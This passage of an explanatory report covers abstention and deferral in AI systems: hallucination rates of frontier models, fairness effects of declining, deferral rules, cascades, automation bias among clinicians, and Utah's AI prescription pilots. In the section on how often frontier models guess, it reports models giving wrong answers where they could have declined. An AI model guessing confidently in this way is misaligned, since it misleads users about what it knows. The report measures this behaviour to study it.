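| TruthRL (r = 0) | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TruthRL beat the threshold on the original model, but not because it had learned better when to decline. At a fixed coverage, training can lower the number of wrong answers in only two ways:

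errors left = original errors − net errors corrected − wrong answers withheld

The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, and on 84.6% of those declined using the threshold on semantic entropy (the measure of how widely samples differ in meaning). TruthRL's advantage therefore came from correcting the original model's wrong answers, which ordinary training for accuracy can also do.

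The combination in the last column had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points over three settings of the abstention reward. It did about five points better on Qwen3-8B, which writes out long reasoning, but slightly worse on the other two models. Its more dependable advantage is that a team can change the threshold without retraining the model. But the classifier needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations, which rules it out for most commercial models.

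### How often frontier models guess

Leading models differ in how readily they decline. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports each model's hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. At high effort, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

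Other models guess far more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, using an earlier version of the questions, that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered, which implies a rate of roughly 70% (22/32).

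The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% unanswered. Its coverage was about 63% with a selective risk of 7%, compared with 90% and 24% for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude answered more questions correctly, but its users would also have seen nearly five times as many wrong answers. Under Chow's costs, Gemini's behaviour is better when a wrong answer costs more than about 1.5 times as much as an abstention.

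Rankings by accuracy hide this difference because accuracy counts an abstention and a wrong answer alike, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on this test.

These rates describe single answers. A vote would expose the guesses only where they vary from one sample to the next.

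### Who gets no answer

Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2021 that declining uncertain cases can also widen the gaps in accuracy between groups, even when average accuracy improves. It can even make the answers for one group less accurate than they were without abstention.

Suppose a system assesses 800 patients from a majority group and 200 from a minority group that was rare in its training data. In the majority group, q is 0.9 for every patient. In the minority group, q is 0.6 for 160 patients and 0.1 for the other 40. The system takes five votes per patient and either answers every case by majority vote or answers only when the votes are unanimous.

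| Group | Accuracy, every case | Accuracy, unanimous only | Coverage, unanimous only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.1% | almost 100% | 59% |
| Minority | 54.8% | 33.0% | 19% |
| All patients | 90.3% | 95.0% | 51% |

Overall accuracy rises by nearly five points, but minority patients get fewer answers, and a larger share of those answers are wrong. The system declines most of the 160 cases in which the samples disagree, although the vote was usually right in those cases. It answers more of the 40 cases in which the samples agree on the wrong answer. This rule would meet an overall risk target of 10%, even though two thirds of its answers for minority patients are wrong.

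Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found a related problem in small open models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups changed moderately after calibration, a single overall threshold exceeded its risk limit in up to 47% of trials. They grouped questions by subject and difficulty, so the result doesn't measure harm to groups of people, but the same statistics would apply to such groups.

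The remedy sets a separate threshold for each group and divides δ among the groups. On a set of school science questions, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the method either declined every question or still exceeded the limit for some groups.

Separate thresholds also need enough labelled cases from every group. Showing with 95% confidence that a single group's error rate is at most 10% takes at least 29 answered cases without an error. Showing this for five groups at once takes at least 44 such cases from each. A small group may therefore get no automated answers. Whether that protects or disadvantages its members depends on how quickly and how well someone else handles their cases.

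## When should a case go to a person or a stronger model?

A system should send a case to a person or a stronger model when doing so would improve the decision enough to justify the extra time and money. The first model's uncertainty is only part of this comparison. For example, a pharmacist may do no better than the model on a prescription that leaves out the patient's kidney function, but much better on one that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

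### The deferral rule

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed penalty, regardless of who handles the case afterwards. Deferral sends the case to a known reviewer, so the calculation should include that reviewer's errors. For a given case, let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, r the chance that the reviewer's answer would be right, L the loss from a wrong answer, and c the cost of the review.

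1. Keeping the model's answer has an expected loss of (1 − p)L.
2. Deferring has an expected loss of (1 − r)L + c.
3. Deferring is therefore better when (1 − p)L > (1 − r)L + c, which means

r − p > c/L

If the reviewer is always right, this is Chow's rule. Otherwise, the decision depends on how much more accurate the reviewer is than the model on that case. If a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer, the difference has to be more than ten percentage points to justify deferring. If the reviewer is less accurate than the model, deferring adds errors even when the review is free. When a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, steps 1 and 2 weight each kind of error by its harm, but the comparison is otherwise the same.

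### Spending a reviewer's time

Suppose a model has processed 1,000 prescriptions and a pharmacist has five hours to check some of them. The prescriptions fall into three groups, and the model's confidence matches its accuracy in each.

| Prescriptions | Number | Model right | Pharmacist right | Minutes per review | Errors prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 100 | 55% | 60% | 10 | 0.3 |
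| Unusual dosing schedule | 100 | 80% | 98% | 4 | 2.7 |
| Routine | 800 | 97% | 99% | 2 | 0.6 |

Starting with the least confident cases, the pharmacist can review 30 prescriptions with missing information in five hours and prevent 1.5 errors on average. In the same time, the pharmacist could review 75 of the unusual schedules and prevent 13.5 errors. Even the routine prescriptions, 97% of which the model gets right, are a better use of the time than the incomplete ones. Calling the clinic about the incomplete prescriptions would help more than a second opinion.

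When review time is limited, the best cases to send are those where review reduces expected loss the most per minute. In this example, every error does the same harm. If errors on the incomplete prescriptions were nine times as harmful as the others, reviewing them would reduce expected loss as much per minute as reviewing the unusual schedules.

### Learning to defer

Using the rule requires estimating r for each kind of case from the reviewer's own record. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training the model and the decision to defer together, an approach they called *learning to defer*. The training loss counts the model's error if the system keeps a case, and the human's error plus a penalty if it passes the case on. The model can then specialise in cases that people find hard, because the loss ignores its errors on the cases passed to them. They tested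 the idea with simulated decision-makers, including biased ones.

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the approach a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. Their model has one output for each possible answer and one more for "defer", and these outputs, written g, are probabilities that add up to 1. On a training case whose correct answer is y, the loss is

−ln g(y) − 1(expert was right) · ln g(defer)

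The first term rewards the model for putting probability on the correct answer. The second rewards it for putting probability on "defer", but only when the expert got the case right. Over many similar cases where each answer y is correct with probability p(y) and the expert is right with probability r, the average loss is lowest when g(y) = p(y)/(1 + r) and g(defer) = r/(1 + r). "Defer" then gets the most probability exactly when r is higher than every p(y), which is the deferral rule with a free review.

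The method needs both the correct answer and the expert's answer for each training case. The expert answers show only how those experts perform, so a hospital that replaces specialists with trainees would have to collect the trainees' answers.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and its partners published in 2023, applied the idea to medical images without retraining the diagnostic model. It uses the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from past cases to learn the score ranges in which the model is more reliable than clinicians. It sends cases outside those ranges to clinicians. On past mammograms from British breast screening, it would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with an arbitrator, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians.

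CoDoC distinguishes cases only by the model's score. If incomplete prescriptions and unusual schedules got the same score, it would treat them alike, although a pharmacist can help with only one of them. The test also used opinions clinicians had already given in their normal work, and people who receive only the cases a machine has rejected may perform differently.

### Sending split votes to a stronger model

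In a cascade, a cheap model answers first and only some cases go on to a more expensive one. Disagreement among the cheap model's samples is a convenient trigger for passing a case on because it needs no labels or training.

How well escalating split votes works depends on the kind of error. In both sets of 1,000 prescriptions from earlier, q is 0.9 on 850 prescriptions. On the other 150, q is 0.1 in one set and 0.5 in the other. The cheap model answers three times, and any split vote goes to a stronger model that has a 95% chance of being right on every prescription. The costs use the earlier prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with caching for the repeated samples.

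| Method | Accuracy, q = 0.1 on the 150 | Accuracy, q = 0.5 on the 150 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three cheap samples | 83.0% | 90.1% | $37 |
| Cascade | 87.6% | 96.3% | $59 to $65 |
| Stronger model on every case | 95.0% | 95.0% | $80 |

The cascade costs less than the stronger model alone and is slightly more accurate if the cheap model's answers on the hard prescriptions are guesses. But if the cheap model is consistently wrong on them, about 110 wrong answers are unanimous, so the cascade doesn't send them to the stronger model. In that case, the team saves about $21 but makes 74 more mistakes than it would using the stronger model alone.

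The team could detect the difference by also sending an expert a random sample of 50 unanimous prescriptions. On average, the expert would find seven or eight errors in the first set and one or two in the second.

In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) tested such a cascade on multiple-choice questions about short clips, where viewers have to infer the answer from cues such as where a character is looking. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered each question three times, and its answers sometimes differed even at temperature 0. If all three answers agreed, the system returned that answer. Otherwise, it sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8, which saw 24 still frames instead of the video. The table gives the scores on 172 test questions.

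| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| One Gemini call | 78.5 |
| Best of the three Gemini runs | 80.2 |
| Vote of three Gemini answers | 77.4 |
| Cascade from Gemini to Claude | 82.0 |

The vote got about two fewer questions right than a single call, a difference too small to rule out chance. Saluru attributes the loss to mistakes that recur across samples. But a mistake that appears in all three samples would give the vote the same score as a single call. The vote does worse only when a wrong answer wins two to one and the single call is right.

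The vote and the cascade give the same answers to the 141 unanimous questions, so the difference between them comes entirely from the other 31, where Claude got about eight more right than the vote did. Giving Claude 48 frames instead of 24 lowered the cascade's score from 82.0% to 78.4%. Saluru made that comparison on the test questions, so the 82.0% may be somewhat too high.

The gain was smaller on a larger set of 1,001 questions. The cascade sent 207 of them to Claude and answered 14 more questions correctly than the best of three Gemini runs. If exactly one of the two models was right on half of those 207, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. However, the best of three runs is also harder to beat than a typical run.

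On the same set, the cascade got 316 questions wrong. Claude made at most 207 of those errors, so the disagreement trigger missed at least 109, all on questions where the three Gemini answers agreed.

The Claude calls for the test set cost about $5, which Saluru says added no more than 30% to the cost of the Gemini calls. At that rate, Claude could have answered all 172 questions for about $28, compared with at least $22 for the cascade. The main comparison doesn't include Claude answering alone, which is the first alternative a team should try when the savings are this small.

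### Is a person more accurate than the model?

A human reviewer is not always more accurate than the model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases to diagnose, with or without help from GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it.

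On cases like these, sending the model's answers to an unaided physician would have made them worse on average. But a written case already contains the facts that matter, while a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or notice something nobody wrote down. The physicians may also have done better on the cases the model got wrong, which an average can't show.

Newer trials are more favourable to teams of people and models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after their own, but physicians working with the AI were not reliably better than the AI alone.

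### What happens when the reviewer sees the model's answer

The randomised trial mentioned earlier, in which wrong suggestions lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, was published by Qazi and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

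Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with altered ones.

Those averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong suggestion. If they cover all six cases and the whole loss came from the three altered ones, the loss on those three was about 28 points. Physicians could also choose whether to consult the model, and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done without advice.

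If a system defers only its doubtful cases, the suggestions it shows reviewers are likely to be wrong more often than if it deferred cases of every kind. Suppose a pharmacist working alone is right on 90% of deferred cases, a correct suggestion raises that to 97%, and a wrong one lowers it to 70%. Showing the suggestion then helps only if it is right more than about 74% of the time (20/27). In both sets of prescriptions above, a 2–1 majority is right 77% to 78% of the time, so showing its answer would raise the pharmacist's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and showing a slightly worse model's answer would lower it.

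Showing the vote count could make this worse, because a reviewer may be less willing to overrule "four of five samples agree" than a single suggestion. Qazi and colleagues did not test vote counts, so this is a guess, but the risk is a good reason to ask for the reviewer's own answer before revealing the vote.

Wrong AI advice can still mislead reviewers who give their own answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times and corrected a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. Recording the first answer at least lets a team count these reversals and seek a third opinion when one occurs.

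There may also be a legal reason to have a person review a case before seeing the AI's output. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) cites a study of malpractice claims against radiologists. About 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

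Explanations do not reliably protect human reviewers from biased AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which such recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Errors that the reviewer shares

Even a reviewer who never sees the model's answer may make the same mistake, because both rely on the same record. Suppose the model misses 10% of dangerous prescriptions and a pharmacist working alone also misses 10%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 1%. If the pharmacist misses 40% of the prescriptions that the model misses, perhaps because the same test result is absent, they both miss the same 4%. How much deferral helps depends on the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the system sends, which can be far below their usual accuracy. As with votes from different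 models, only a test on the actual task can measure how much their errors overlap.

People who see a model's answer before judging a case can make many more errors when that answer is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

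*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in a trial of a real system for reading lung tissue. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap, but they show why a team shouldn't estimate r from someone else's reviewers.

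### Too many cases to check

Reviewers also become less accurate when a system sends them too many cases. The cascade above flags 270 of every 1,000 prescriptions when q is 0.1 on the misleading ones. At four minutes each, a pharmacist reviewing them in place of the stronger model would need 18 hours. With five hours a day, the pharmacist can either review 75 properly, adding 195 to the backlog for every 1,000 prescriptions, or spend just over a minute on each. If a one-minute check is no more accurate than the model, the review prevents no errors.

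The deferral rule therefore has to use the reviewer's accuracy under the actual workload. The cost c also rises with the workload, because every extra case makes the others wait. Once the queue is full, the system should defer a new case only if review would help it more than it would help a case already waiting.

Research on automation may explain why reviewers miss errors when they are overloaded. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that reviewers also defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. Cases that are difficult for a model may well be harder to check too.

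The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice led experts to reverse correct judgements about 7% of the time, with or without a time limit. Their estimates appeared to be further from the truth when the experts were hurried, but 38 reversals were too few to test this pattern properly.

A team can measure its reviewers' accuracy by mixing in cases with known answers, some with a wrong suggestion attached. Counting how often reviewers approve the model's answers isn't enough, since a high approval rate can mean that the model is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking closely.

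### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot that Utah authorised in October 2026 reduces human review in stages. The company Nolla Health uses an AI system to prescribe acne treatments to adults from a questionnaire and a scan of the face. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the plan:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
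2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

The system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time, causes no serious adverse events, and receives written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports a tighter schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

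The pilot limits the possible harm as well as the chance of error. It covers only treatments applied to the skin, excludes severe acne and lets the system choose only from preapproved options. These limits lower L in the deferral rule, so fewer cases justify the cost of a physician's time. The state's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

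The early stages can rule out only fairly common problems. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the risk could still be nearly 3%, and if none of 500 does, it could still be 0.6%. Agreement may also overstate accuracy if physicians see the proposed prescription before they decide, as the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests.

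In the third stage, most errors would go unreviewed unless they caused a noticeable problem. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would contain none of the ten about 35% of the time. Reviewing a sample gives an estimate of how often the system errs, but it protects only the patients whose prescriptions are in the sample. Only escalated cases are sent to a physician because of something about the case itself.

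Utah may soon define review more strictly. Nonalgorithmic reports that draft legislation the state posted on 24 November 2026 would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or using a reviewer who has too many outputs or too little time would not qualify. The second and third stages of the acne pilot would not meet that standard, though the draft would still allow such systems under a special agreement with the state.

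Looser review may start later than planned, even when it is permitted. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Utah's pilot with Doctronic, whose AI helps renew existing prescriptions, was still in its first phase in November, with a practitioner authorising every request. In April, the state's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal calls for a fresh clinical assessment.
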